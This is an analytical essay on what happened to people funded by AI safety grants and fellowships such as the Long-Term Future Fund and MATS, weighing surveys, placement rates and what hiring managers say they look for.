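Bloom thought his startup years had helped him most, because he could build things without waiting for anyone else and explain why they were worth building. He was also one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular software package for interpretability research, and he ran the career program at ARENA. So although he had no manager, several people in the field had seen him work.

Early in 2024 Bloom posted a progress report on Manifund, which had given him his third grant. The research had gone more slowly than he expected. After several negative results, he and Bailey had found and altered how a small model represented its surroundings. In a second project, with Matthew Watkins, he had shown that researchers could edit a language model's information about the letters in a word. The posts about these two projects were not very popular. Some researchers told him that the slow progress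 might be a sign to change direction, and he did not feel he could claim to have advanced the field much.

Bloom asked his main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a technique that separates a network's internal activity into many concepts, which people can often recognize. They agreed, as did Neel Nanda, who supervised the new work through MATS. Lightspeed Grants gave Bloom six more months of funding. He still had to worry about costs that an employer would normally cover. He estimated that a basic set of twelve training runs would cost about $400, and suspected that he would need two to five times his old computing budget of $10,000 a year.

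According to *Joseph Bloom*, MATS's profile of its former fellow, Bloom went on to write SAE Lens, a software package for this kind of research. He also co-founded Decode Research, which builds research infrastructure for AI safety. By July 2025, nearly three years after leaving the startup, he was publishing work from the UK AI Security Institute. Over that period he had relied on money from at least four funders.

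Bloom's experience supports Larsen's claim about productivity fairly well. His research picked up after he had a mentor and a program, and other researchers told him that a change might be due. But working alone does not fully explain his slow start. Bloom also blamed a bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be, and a team could have made the same bet.

The fallback also worked, though Larsen could hardly have foreseen how, because Bloom's eventual employer, like Bailey's, did not yet exist when the LTFF made its grant. The money kept Bloom in the field until there was a suitable job. He found two more funders in the meantime, which someone with less engineering experience and fewer collaborators might not have managed.

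### When independence is the aim

All of these arguments treat a job at an organization as the better outcome. Wentworth's guide is for people who disagree. When he wrote it in 2021, he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, chose his own research problems and thought it an awesome job. He distinguished self-employment, which can include having a mentor or following someone else's plan, from full independence, which means setting your own agenda. Bloom was self-employed at MATS but only partly independent in this fuller sense.

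Wentworth based his case on the claim that alignment researchers lacked both answers and an agreed way to think about the problems. He compared them with writers on optics before Newton, each of whom had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In his view, such a field needs people with fresh approaches who are not committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organizations. A job with a manager and a set agenda could keep them from pursuing those approaches.

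Independent researchers still have to convince a funder. According to Wentworth's summary, Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, thought that applicants for alignment research grants usually succeeded in one of three ways. Some wrote an application showing that they understood the problem and had a real strategy, which was rare. Others had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had already shown their understanding in public writing. Wentworth advised newcomers to write posts, which would bring them feedback and contacts over time. Writing could therefore supply some of what an employee gets from a manager and colleagues.

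The LTFF did support a few people in this way for years. For two of them, Alexander Turner and Vanessa Kosoy, another grant was a sign that the last one had gone well. The fund gave Turner grants in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and then approved $220,000 for another year of research. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions but considered these among the fund's best grants in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than he had expected. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. Habryka had engaged little with her technical work and relied mostly on good references and her contributions to other discussions.

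Few people on a first upskilling grant are in that position. Wentworth wrote mainly for readers who already had technical skills, probably at graduate level, had their own ideas, and liked working without a template. He left a data science job in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019, so he also had to support himself for about a year. He thought someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could make the same transition in a few months. rmoehn, who disliked reading research papers and was never sure his work was useful, would have been poorly suited to this kind of work even with steady funding.

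Conditions have also changed since 2021. Wentworth called the LTFF the best funder for this sort of work, and said it complained of having too few good projects to fund. Within two years it was turning away work it would once have funded, and now it is closing. Wentworth also described alignment as largely a problem about technology that didn't exist yet, whereas much of the research Bloom published in 2026 consists of experiments on existing models. Such experiments need computing power and often a team. Independence is still a reasonable goal for an established theorist with a public record and more than one possible funder, but a newcomer with six months of funding and no research to show should probably look for a mentor or a job before the money runs out.

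## Where former grantees ended up

No funder seems to have published a count of what its individual grantees went on to do. The direct evidence is a quick look by the head of the LTFF at 18 people, an outsider's review of 23 early grants, and the public careers of a few grantees who became well known.

### Eighteen early-career grantees

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, spent 20 minutes looking up about 18 of its grantees and found at least 14 in clearly relevant work. He reported this in a forum comment some time before the 2025 EA Global conference in New York. The comment appears on the forum page *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*.

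Parikh knew the field well enough to recognize relevant work from a short online profile. But he was checking his own fund's choices, and he didn't say how he picked the 18. He didn't think the result should change other people's minds much.

Fourteen of 18 is 78%. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the fund's early-career grantees, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91%, which is too wide to tell whether the fund retains just over half of them or about nine in ten.

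The interval accounts only for chance, and bias in how Parikh chose names could matter more. Suppose that half of all early-career grantees stayed in the field, and that Parikh was three times as likely to think of those who stayed, because he still met them at conferences or read their work. He would then expect to find 75% of his sample in relevant work, which is almost exactly what he found.

The four people Parikh could not place may still have been in the field. Finding them could only raise the rate in his sample, to 100% if all four were in relevant work.

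His definition of success was broad, though. He counted anything clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who had studied machine learning on a grant and now organized effective altruism conferences would presumably have counted, as would someone living on another grant. Parikh didn't say how many people were in each situation. If four of the 14 successes were on new grants, for example, ten of the 18, or 56%, would have had a job or a university place.

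A former MATS fellow who had also benefited from early-career funding had a gloomier impression. Many people in the fellow's cohort got grants to continue their research after the program, and the fellow thought relatively little had come of these. Like Parikh, the fellow had no statistics. They could easily both be right, because Parikh was judging what people worked on rather than the quality of their research, and people can spend years in a field without producing anything important.

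### Twenty-three projects from 2018 and 2019

The oldest and most systematic review is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which looked at the grants the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. Ozzie Gooen, whose forecasting project received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the review. Sempere left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. In those cases, people had told him things without expecting him to evaluate them.

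For each of the other 23, he searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and judged how the project had turned out compared with expectations. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He kept the searches brief, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
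| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 projects, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The share rises to 65% without the six projects that Sempere could not judge, and to 74% if all six are assumed to have gone well. Sempere gave a success rate of 30–40%. He did not show how he got that range, but the 11 projects make up 39% of all 28 grants, including the five he left out, and they received 33% of the money. The success rate therefore ranges from about a third to three-quarters, depending on how it is calculated.

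The six projects he could not judge received about $48,000 on average, compared with about $30,000 for the other 17, so they were not just tiny grants that nobody had bothered to write about.

Sempere rated projects, not careers, so none of these percentages is a placement rate. In one of his two examples, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. In the other, Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community center in Moscow, which survived and moved its events online during the pandemic. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected. Neither man had asked for money to get a job in alignment. The April 2019 round also paid for a careers workshop and for work on preventing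 burnout.

Even for alignment researchers, a project's rating could differ from how the grantee's career went. A grantee who dropped the project after a month to join a lab would have left little for Sempere to find, while one who finished a good paper and then spent a year unemployed would have scored well.

Sempere observed that grantees who already had experience with the work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. He thought this fitted a model in which people first work on something for free, show that they can do it, and later get paid. Sean Peters got his first grant this way. The pattern is less encouraging for career changers, who usually want money for something they have not done before. But Sempere gave no numbers for the difference, and with 23 projects in several fields, there may have been too few cases to be sure of it.

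A reader of the review complained that a success rate means little if nobody can see which projects the reviewer considered failures. The reader also wanted a comparison with other funders. Sempere had written an assessment of every grantee, and some of the LTFF's managers had read it and found it at least somewhat useful. He kept it private because he thought some people would find a public verdict unwelcome, unfair or stressful. Most had probably taken a risk worth taking, and a bad review could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. His judgments were also fairly speculative, and a mistake could do the person a lot of harm.

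Those are good reasons, especially for a review based on quick searches. The drawback is that nobody else can take the same 23 grants and count jobs instead of project results.

The review is also a poor guide to later grantees. Readers told Sempere that the LTFF of 2018 was already quite different from that of 2021, and the fund began making large numbers of upskilling grants only after the rounds he studied. In late 2024, one of its managers wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that the fund was making fewer transition grants to people at the very start of their careers. It increasingly preferred people who had succeeded in other careers or already had some training. The manager's main example of the trained group was MATS fellows, and usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the fund. A grantee who comes from MATS with a mentor and a research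 project should find work more easily than one who has just left a software job, so good results for recent grantees would be weak evidence of how earlier ones fared.

### The evaluation the LTFF expected to publish

In 2023 someone asked the LTFF what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in their subject several years later. The fund had no public data to offer. Its representative said it was evaluating past grants, would look at upskilling grants in particular, and expected to publish the evaluations eventually. The fund wanted outside groups to help with most of this work to reduce bias, and hoped to share some data within a few months.

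The representative also said that some "lightweight" internal checks suggested that upskilling grants were often pretty useful, and that people often moved into valuable work soon afterward, though not always in the area they had studied. The representative said the fund had little evidence covering several years because it had been making such grants for only a year or two. A reader pointed out that the LTFF had paid someone $10,000 to study machine learning as early as 2019. The representative admitted the mistake and promised to tell the evaluators about the early cases.

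One person wanted the data because a known success rate would affect how often they recommended upskilling and independent research to other people. People were already advising others for or against this route without knowing how often it worked.

The evaluation does not appear to have been published by late 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure that August without mentioning the evaluation, but the announcement helps explain why follow-up was always weak. The fund was designed to rely on managers who spent most of their time on other work, such as research or running organizations. This gave applicants expert judges but left the managers few hours to find out what had happened to people after their funding ran out.

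In the fund's early years, one of its managers said he would like to follow up on grants but lacked the time. For the time being, he expected to look closely at past grants when the same people applied again. That is a sensible way to decide on a second grant, but a bad way to learn about careers, because people who have joined a lab or returned to their old profession have little reason to reapply. Those who do reapply are mostly people who still depend on grants.

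A critic who studied EA Funds for a 2022 contest found that it had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing an assessment of their results.

EA Funds says the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will publish quarterly reports that assess its impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The new fund's grantees have only just started, so the reports can't show much about their careers for some years. EA Funds has not said that the reports will also cover people the LTFF paid.

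### What other funders' records show

Other funders of individuals have published even less that outsiders can use. Open Philanthropy reported its career grants for 2022 to 2024 as a single sum, so readers cannot repeat Parikh's exercise with its grantees.

The LTFF at least has a public database. Nicolae (2024), a forum user, searched it for results and complained in *Review of Past Grants* that a number of the selected proposals had produced no published papers. Some of these grants were for tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. Donors may fairly ask to see the research they paid for, but a missing paper is weak evidence about a career. Jay Bailey got his government job without publishing the deception result that had excited him most, and an upskilling grant need not produce a paper.

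The blogger Scott Alexander offers a better model for following up with grantees, although his program mostly funds work outside AI alignment. He gives grants for science, policy and technology through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), he asked everyone he had funded in late 2021 and early 2024 to report what had happened since. Several projects had failed or changed direction, and he published those results alongside the successes.

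His list includes two routes into AI safety that a count of alignment grants would miss. An anonymous grantee received help with interviewing for a professorship, got the job, and now leads AI safety research at a university. A small team received money for software to check the designs of clinical trials. After GPT-4 came out, they switched to AI safety, and two of them worked on interpretability at Anthropic. One of the two had returned to research outside the company a few weeks before writing his update. A count could therefore list him as an AI lab employee or an independent researcher, depending on when it was done.

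Asking people directly did not reach everyone either. Alexander's request went into many spam folders, and he received no update that year from six of the first 24 projects on his list. It was unclear what their silence meant. One of the six had received money for research before a PhD, and his LinkedIn profile suggested that he had started one.

### Alexander Turner and Marius Hobbhahn

Some grantees are easy to follow because they became prominent. Alexander Turner was a PhD student at Oregon State University when the LTFF began funding him. Bergal and colleagues list grants to him of $30,000 in 2020 for work on why AI systems might seek power, $30,000 in 2021 for work on avoiding side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led, which had found a way to steer a language model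 by adding to its internal activity. He later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Turner's path shows how grants can eventually lead to an alignment job at a lab, but it is weak evidence of what a grant does for someone with no other support or research record. He already had a university place when the funding began, and his first three listed grants came to about $30,000 a year, closer to a supplement than a salary. He had been publishing research for several years by the time the fund approved $220,000 for a full year of independent work.

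Marius Hobbhahn received a research grant in February 2022 and another $50,000 three months later to pilot a program for approaching promising people and encouraging them to enter AI safety sooner. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research. Neither grant was for starting a research organization, so if the grants contributed to Apollo, someone who judged them only by their titles might overlook their most important result.

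Both men had the kind of career that a career-transition grant is meant to lead to, so good careers do sometimes follow these grants. But people know about these two because of what they did later. Turner was unusually visible even at the start. In a 2019 discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a commenter noted that most people with recent LTFF grants for independent AI safety research had little or no online presence, and Turner was one of only two exceptions the commenter could name. The other grantees from those rounds are much harder to follow, and their careers may have been very different.

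Funders select in the same way when they describe their best work. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal named seven public grantees that stood out to her as great, including a forecasting tournament, a podcast, Miles's videos and SERI MATS. The individual researchers on her list were Vanessa Kosoy and David Krueger, both already established. The list included no beginners whom the fund had paid to learn. Similarly, in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, the managers explained 15 of their 327 grants at any length, and none of the 15 was an upskilling grant.

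In late 2024, an LTFF manager wrote that they believed many people doing useful work on existential risk owed a sizable part of their career start to the fund. The manager suggested that readers test this by searching for the names of people they respected in the field, especially junior ones, together with "LTFF".

Checking whether successful researchers once had grants doesn't show what share of grantees succeeded. Suppose a reader thinks of 20 respected researchers and finds that ten of them once had LTFF money. If the fund supported 15 beginners, two-thirds of them did well. If it supported 200, only 5% did. The search would give the same result in both cases because it leaves out the other grantees.

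### Grantees nobody can find

A proper count would require a full list of grantees, which no outsider has. EA Funds told applicants in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* that it could make anonymous grants without public reporting. Of the LTFF's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 (16%) asked the fund not to report on their grants at all. Their grants totaled $1.41 million.

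Others allowed the fund to publish a description but not their name. Of the first 71 grants in the report's main list, dated January to May 2022, 21 went to "Anonymous". Several paid for study, including $3,000 to gain a background in technical AI and $1,400 for an online course in reinforcement learning. One was $55,000 for independent alignment research. If anonymity was as common in the rest of the list, roughly four in ten grantees from those 16 months either appear without a name or don't appear at all.

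People have ordinary reasons to want privacy. Someone applying for a grant while still employed may not want their manager to find out, and this group might include many people who tried alignment and quietly went back to their old work. Someone who hopes to work in government may not want a public link to a particular movement, and this group could include people with excellent jobs in the field. Alexander's anonymous professor shows that people whose names are withheld can be successful. It is therefore hard to guess whether a count based on named grantees is too high or too low.

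Knowing a grantee's name is not always enough to find out what happened to them. Parikh could not place 22% of his sample, and Sempere found very little about 26% of the projects he looked at. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished, hard for outsiders to understand, or hard to find.

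Finding no public trace of a former grantee is probably a mildly bad sign about their career. Labs and universities often list their researchers, and researchers tend to publish papers, posts or code, so someone who appears in none of these places is less likely than other grantees to hold a public research job. They may still work on a lab's security team, in a government department, or at a small nonprofit with no staff page. The 65% figure from Sempere's review leaves missing people out of the total, which is probably too generous, but counting them all as failures would be too harsh.

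Funders could solve much of this themselves, because they know whom they paid. EA Funds plans to leave private grants out of the Transformative AI Fund's public database but include them in the totals it reports. Funders could do the same for careers and, without naming anyone, publish how many former grantees work at labs, study for PhDs or have left the field. Parikh said he could have emailed the four people he had failed to place. Emailing all of the LTFF's individual grantees to ask where they work and what they do there would still be more useful than any search by an outsider.

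## What surveys of fellowship alumni add

Nobody has counted what the LTFF's grantees went on to do, so the closest figures come from fellowships. MATS has surveyed its former fellows several times, and an outsider has used LinkedIn to look up hundreds of people from nine programs.

Many former fellows are also grantees. MATS lists Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants among the funders of its alumni's independent research, and Jay Bailey held one grant before MATS and another after it. Former fellows also want the same jobs and PhD places as people who studied alone. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 24% of that winter's fellows said they would most likely have done independent alignment research with no mentor if they hadn't joined the program.

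Fellows have advantages that lone grantees lack. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, listed three in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*: a reference from a senior researcher, a place won in a demanding selection process, and usually a paper. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 63% had met a research collaborator there. MATS is also more selective, accepting 15% of its 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, less than half the LTFF's approval rate in the preceding period. Former fellows should therefore do better on average than people who spent a grant studying at home, though no one has measured by how much.

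### The first four MATS programs

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those alumni. Of the respondents, 49% (about 35 people) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", 29% (about 21) were doing alignment research independently, and one was working on AI capabilities. People on safety teams at the big AI companies generally put themselves in the alignment/control group.

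MATS opened its list of findings with the sum of the first two groups, 78%. This is a fair measure of success by the program's own goals, which are to help people join existing organizations, start new ones or do independent research. For a fellow who wants to know the chances of getting a salary, 49% is a better estimate.

Even 49% is probably too high for that purpose, because it includes interns and apparently some students. Of the 72 respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the people who gave details were typical, about 25 respondents (35%) had taken a job after interviews. That is ten fewer than the number who said they were working or interning on alignment, and some of the 25 jobs may have been in other fields. The others working or interning on alignment could include founders, people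 hired without a formal interview, and PhD students. One respondent, for example, was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun at MATS.

The 85 or so alumni who did not respond matter more than any of these definitions. The true figure for the first group would be 22% if none of them had alignment work and 76% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but successful alumni probably responded at a higher rate.

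Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, surveyed alumni of AI Safety Camp, the program that accepted rmoehn in 2020. They also researched the careers of 101 alumni without relying on their answers. Four of 24 people in the survey (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. Among the 101, Holton and Yagudin found only eight (8%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. The survey gave more favorable results, though the two methods did not measure quite the same thing.

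### Eighteen people after the MATS extension

Some MATS fellows continue their research for several months after the main program in an extension, which ran from April to July in spring 2024. To get in, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan, and had to secure their own funding, which MATS says generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. The LTFF paid Aengus Lynch about $52,000 for six months, according to Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*.

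This makes the extension the closest thing to a follow-up of individual grantees. Its 36 fellows set their own schedules and saw their mentors less often than before, and almost half worked remotely. Unlike a grantee working alone, they still had help from MATS staff, including a research manager.

About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed the fellows again. Eighteen of the 36 responded. The data run to early December 2024.

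| Situation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |
| Technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |

These categories cover only 15 of the 18 fellows. One more had co-founded Decode Research, the organization Joseph Bloom helped start. MATS also wrote that about 17% had found work at established organizations, which would be three people. That figure probably combines the two in the last rows of the table with someone who had taken a technical job outside safety at a leading AI company.

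MATS also sorted the same 18 people by how much safety work they did. It found that 61% worked on AI safety full-time and another 22% did some safety-related work. These groups overlap with those in the table, since an independent researcher or a PhD student could also be working on safety full-time.

The placement rate again depends on which outcomes count as placements. Two of the 18 (11%) worked at a technical safety organization or had founded one. Adding the PhD students brings the rate to 33%, and adding the independent researchers brings it to 67%.

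Most of these fellows had hoped for a different outcome. Sixteen fellows described their plans near the end of the extension, and almost all gave a job at an existing organization as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a leading AI lab and did so, and at least one person with that plan was unemployed. PhD plans worked out better. Two people entered or continued the programs they had listed as their first choice.

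The lab result looks worse beside the mentors' assessments. According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors in the main program that winter judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. The mentors were judging ability, and a capable person still needs a vacancy. MATS itself pointed to the gap between the numbers of safety positions and interested researchers. A lack of published work is a less convincing explanation for the difference, because around three-quarters of the extension fellows had published their research in some form.

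The result has limitations, though. Fellows who got a job straight after the main program had little reason to join the extension, so this group probably leaves out those who found work fastest. Five months is also a short time to apply for research jobs, especially for someone still finishing a paper.

MATS was worried about the three people without employment and called such cases a partial failure of its process for helping fellows leave the program. It counted any position that provided an income and professional engagement as employment, including one in academia or another program. MATS thought some fellows had no good backup plan, while others struggled to move from supervised research into industry or lacked technical skills or research experience. It planned to offer more career coaching.

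Three people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate. The rate for all 36 would be 8% if everyone who did not respond had found work, and 42% if two-thirds of them had not.

### Funding after the fellowship

A later survey asked whether alumni had received funding after MATS. It ran in the third quarter of 2025 and had 123 respondents from the first eight cohorts. The published results come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's internal data, dated May 2026 and meant to help MATS choose its autumn 2026 fellows.

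The analysis gives funding rates for the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was the summer 2023 program or later. The rates in MATS's table correspond to 49 people who had received funding, or 46%. Of the 43 people whose last program began in 2023 or 2024, 33 (77%) had been funded, compared with 16 of the 63 (25%) from the two most recent cohorts and their extensions.

The most recent cohort had barely finished when the survey went out, so its members had had little time to win a grant or to need one. The difference therefore does not mean that funders had lost interest in fellows. The spring 2024 extension also raised the older figure, since it required funding to join and all four of its respondents had received it. The analysis treated blank answers as no funding, so it may undercount funded people.

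Outside funding was a normal next step after the fellowship, at least for the older cohorts. This is unsurprising given how many MATS fellows applied to the LTFF alone. But the published figures do not show who paid, what the money was for or how long it lasted, so a three-month stipend and the first investment in a company could both count as a "yes". They also do not show whether people with funding found jobs sooner than people without it.

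The same table's employer columns are unusable. They put 94% of one group at AI safety organizations and 100% of it at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. They also imply that about 81% of respondents across all nine groups work at frontier labs, which is very hard to reconcile with the 2024 follow-up. The accompanying text gives lower figures for safety organizations. MATS (2026) also cautions that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and recommends treating the survey as an upper bound.

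### Several figures of about 80%

When recruiting for its winter 2026 program, MATS said that 80% of the people who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It again reported about 80% in its announcement for the summer 2026 program, by which time 446 people had taken part in MATS. MATS didn't say in either announcement how many of them were independent researchers.

According to the first announcement, the 80% included more than 200 people at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS had supported about 450 people by then, 98 of them in its latest program, so at most about 350 can have finished before 2025. At least about 57% of those alumni therefore worked at such organizations.

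If MATS counted this way, the share of alumni at organizations was higher than the 49% in the 2024 survey, and independent researchers made up at most 23% of the total, down from 29%. The combined figure would have barely moved from 78%, even though more of the people it counted had jobs. The evidence for this shift is suggestive at best, because fewer than half of alumni answered the survey behind the earlier figure, and MATS did not explain how it calculated the later one.

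The figures for other fellowships are similar. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. About 4.5% of the fellows were at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams.

Clay acknowledged that this estimate was rough. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and said when asked that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. Some of the 647 were still in a fellowship, so they would count as working in AI safety regardless of what they did afterward. Several of the programs train people for policy work, so the figure is not specific to alignment research.

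Clay's counts of repeated fellowships are more reliable, and they are direct evidence on whether people get stuck. Of the 647, 72 (11%) did another fellowship after the one he was tracking. For MATS it was 15 of 218 (7%), and for ERA, another research fellowship, 17 of 84 (20%). This surprised Clay, because he had chosen programs he thought could lead directly to a job. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is career-transition funding with a mentor, and that some people need six months of it instead of three.

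Both could be right, depending on the person. Some MATS extension fellows had wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option, which sounds more like a shortage of alternatives than a training plan. The true share of repeats may be higher than 11%, because current fellows had not yet had a chance to do another program and people tend to leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles.

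The strictest figure comes from Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles at organizations such as OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. This appears to exclude people living on individual grants. The cohort took part in the same winter as the MATS fellows who went on to the spring 2024 extension, but its members had had more than two years to find jobs when Constellation was recruiting for September 2026, compared with five months for the extension fellows. The extra time probably explains some of the gap between the two groups, but Astra may also have chosen people who were easier to employ. Constellation does not give the size of the cohort.

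### A destination or a wait for a job

For many former fellows, independent research seems to have been a stopgap. Several people in the extension follow-up told MATS that they were between positions or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job. Most of those who had considered working independently worried about how stable it would be. Similarly, Kidd wrote that many applicants MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers who cannot find a better option, and that independent research is worse for them than the program would have been.

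Alumni who gave the same answer in the 2024 survey could be in very different situations. One person told MATS that they had applied for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and that short-term grants were "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another had about ten project ideas to pursue independently and planned to start with the quicker ones. The second person sounds like the researchers John Wentworth had in mind when he recommended independence. If both were doing alignment research on their own at the time, they counted equally toward the 78%.

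The Long-Term Future Fund paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders and believed that Anthropic had later hired some of them. The fund did not say how many were hired, or how many others it had paid for similar work.

A better count would split independent researchers into three groups: those who have funding and want to stay independent, those who have funding but are looking for a job, and those who have no funding. For the first group, independent research is as much a career as a job would be. People in the third group are close to unemployed, and may differ from the three unemployed fellows in the extension follow-up only in how they described themselves.

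The 2024 placement rate depends heavily on how many of the 21 independent researchers had funding and wanted to stay independent. If all of them did, 78% would be a reasonable figure, but if only seven did, the rate would be 58%, even counting everyone in the 49% as placed. MATS asked alumni about their career plans but published a selection of comments, not a count.

Comparing the existing surveys does not show how long people stay independent, because the surveys covered different people. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were independent, and most had finished MATS between several months and two years earlier. In the extension follow-up, 33% were independent after five months, but everyone in that group had recently needed individual funding to continue.

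MATS could find out how long alumni stay independent by surveying the same people again. Suppose 30 of 100 alumni are independent six months after a fellowship, and 30 are independent a year later. They might be the same 30 people, some happy to stay independent and others unable to find a job. Or 20 of the first 30 might have found jobs less than 18 months after the fellowship, while 20 other alumni finished a contract or left a PhD and took up a grant. Either survey alone would give 30% in both cases.

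Clay's dataset could supply part of this, and he lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship among the questions it might answer. LinkedIn profiles usually give job dates, so a researcher could measure how long people described themselves as independent and what they did next. The profiles are less useful for telling whether someone wanted to be independent or had any income. To find that out, a survey would have to ask people when their funding ends and whether they have applied for a job in the past four weeks.

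## How employers and PhD programs treat the time

Whether time on a grant looks like a CV gap depends on who reads the CV. An alignment team might count it as research experience, a bank might mistake it for unemployment, and a PhD committee might care only about the resulting paper.

The evidence on how employers treat time spent on an alignment grant comes from what employers say they want, what applicants say happened to them, and experiments with fictitious CVs in other industries. Nobody seems to have sent employers otherwise identical applications with and without such a grant.

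### What labs and nonprofits ask for

At least one leading lab, Anthropic, advises applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. The advice is on its late 2026 recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Anthropic gave the same advice in mid-2025 on an earlier version of the page, *Join the team*, under the heading "We value direct evidence of ability". About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, and about half have PhDs.

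This advice is about finished work, though, and someone who spent six months studying may have none to put at the top of their résumé. It also comes from a recruitment page, which is meant to attract applicants. Anthropic doesn't publish how many applicants with independent research get an interview, and many of the staff who arrived without machine learning experience may have had years of software engineering experience.

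Failed experiments can also count in an applicant's favor. In an advertisement for its interpretability team, Anthropic asked for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". That should help grantees like Joseph Bloom, who had several negative results in his first year, as long as they write them up.

Labs also run programs for people with little experience. Anthropic advertised its 2026 fellowship as open to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". Fellows get funding and a mentor for an experimental project meant to produce public work, such as a paper. A former grantee can apply without explaining the past year, but selection is still competitive.

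The best sign so far that a lab has counted grant-funded research in a candidate's favor is the LTFF's belief that Anthropic hired some grantees of the fund who worked on sparse autoencoders. The LTFF had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024. It also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of a paper by Smith's team on finding interpretable concepts inside language models. Anthropic later published similar research.

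A senior researcher who read a draft of the report said Anthropic's study was much more valuable than the grantees', because it gave other people enough evidence to build on. If so, the grantees may not have needed to produce the best study on the subject to get hired. Having publicly done the same kind of work as the employer may have been enough.

Smaller organizations say similar things. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of 38 people who run organizations in the field. They strongly recommended working in public, through projects, blog posts, comments or videos, so that employers can see that an applicant is capable, energetic and reasonable. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they wanted people with a strong track record, which could come from years of professional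 experience "or a few impressive projects".

The managers who spoke to BlueDot also looked for career choices that showed real concern about AI risk. Leaving a good job for a grant is one such choice, so the time could count in an applicant's favor even before anyone reads the research. But few people could go from a first course to the level of BlueDot's example candidates in six months. One is a research lead who is a recognized expert with publications and collaborators, and the other is an engineer who has shipped good software in a demanding workplace.

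Some applicants may not need a long grant. Several people in Barnes's survey thought that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach enough about AI safety to someone with one to three years of relevant experience. An experienced engineer or policy specialist who takes a year off to read about alignment may therefore be doing more preparation than employers require.

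### A reference can outweigh a paper

Late in 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They relied most on their own experience working with a candidate, or on strong praise from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. Both counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A hiring mistake uses up supervision that is already scarce.

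This can be consistent with Anthropic's advice. A good paper can get a stranger's application read, and employers can then use references to choose among applicants with good papers. A grantee with a good paper but no reference may get interviews but few offers.

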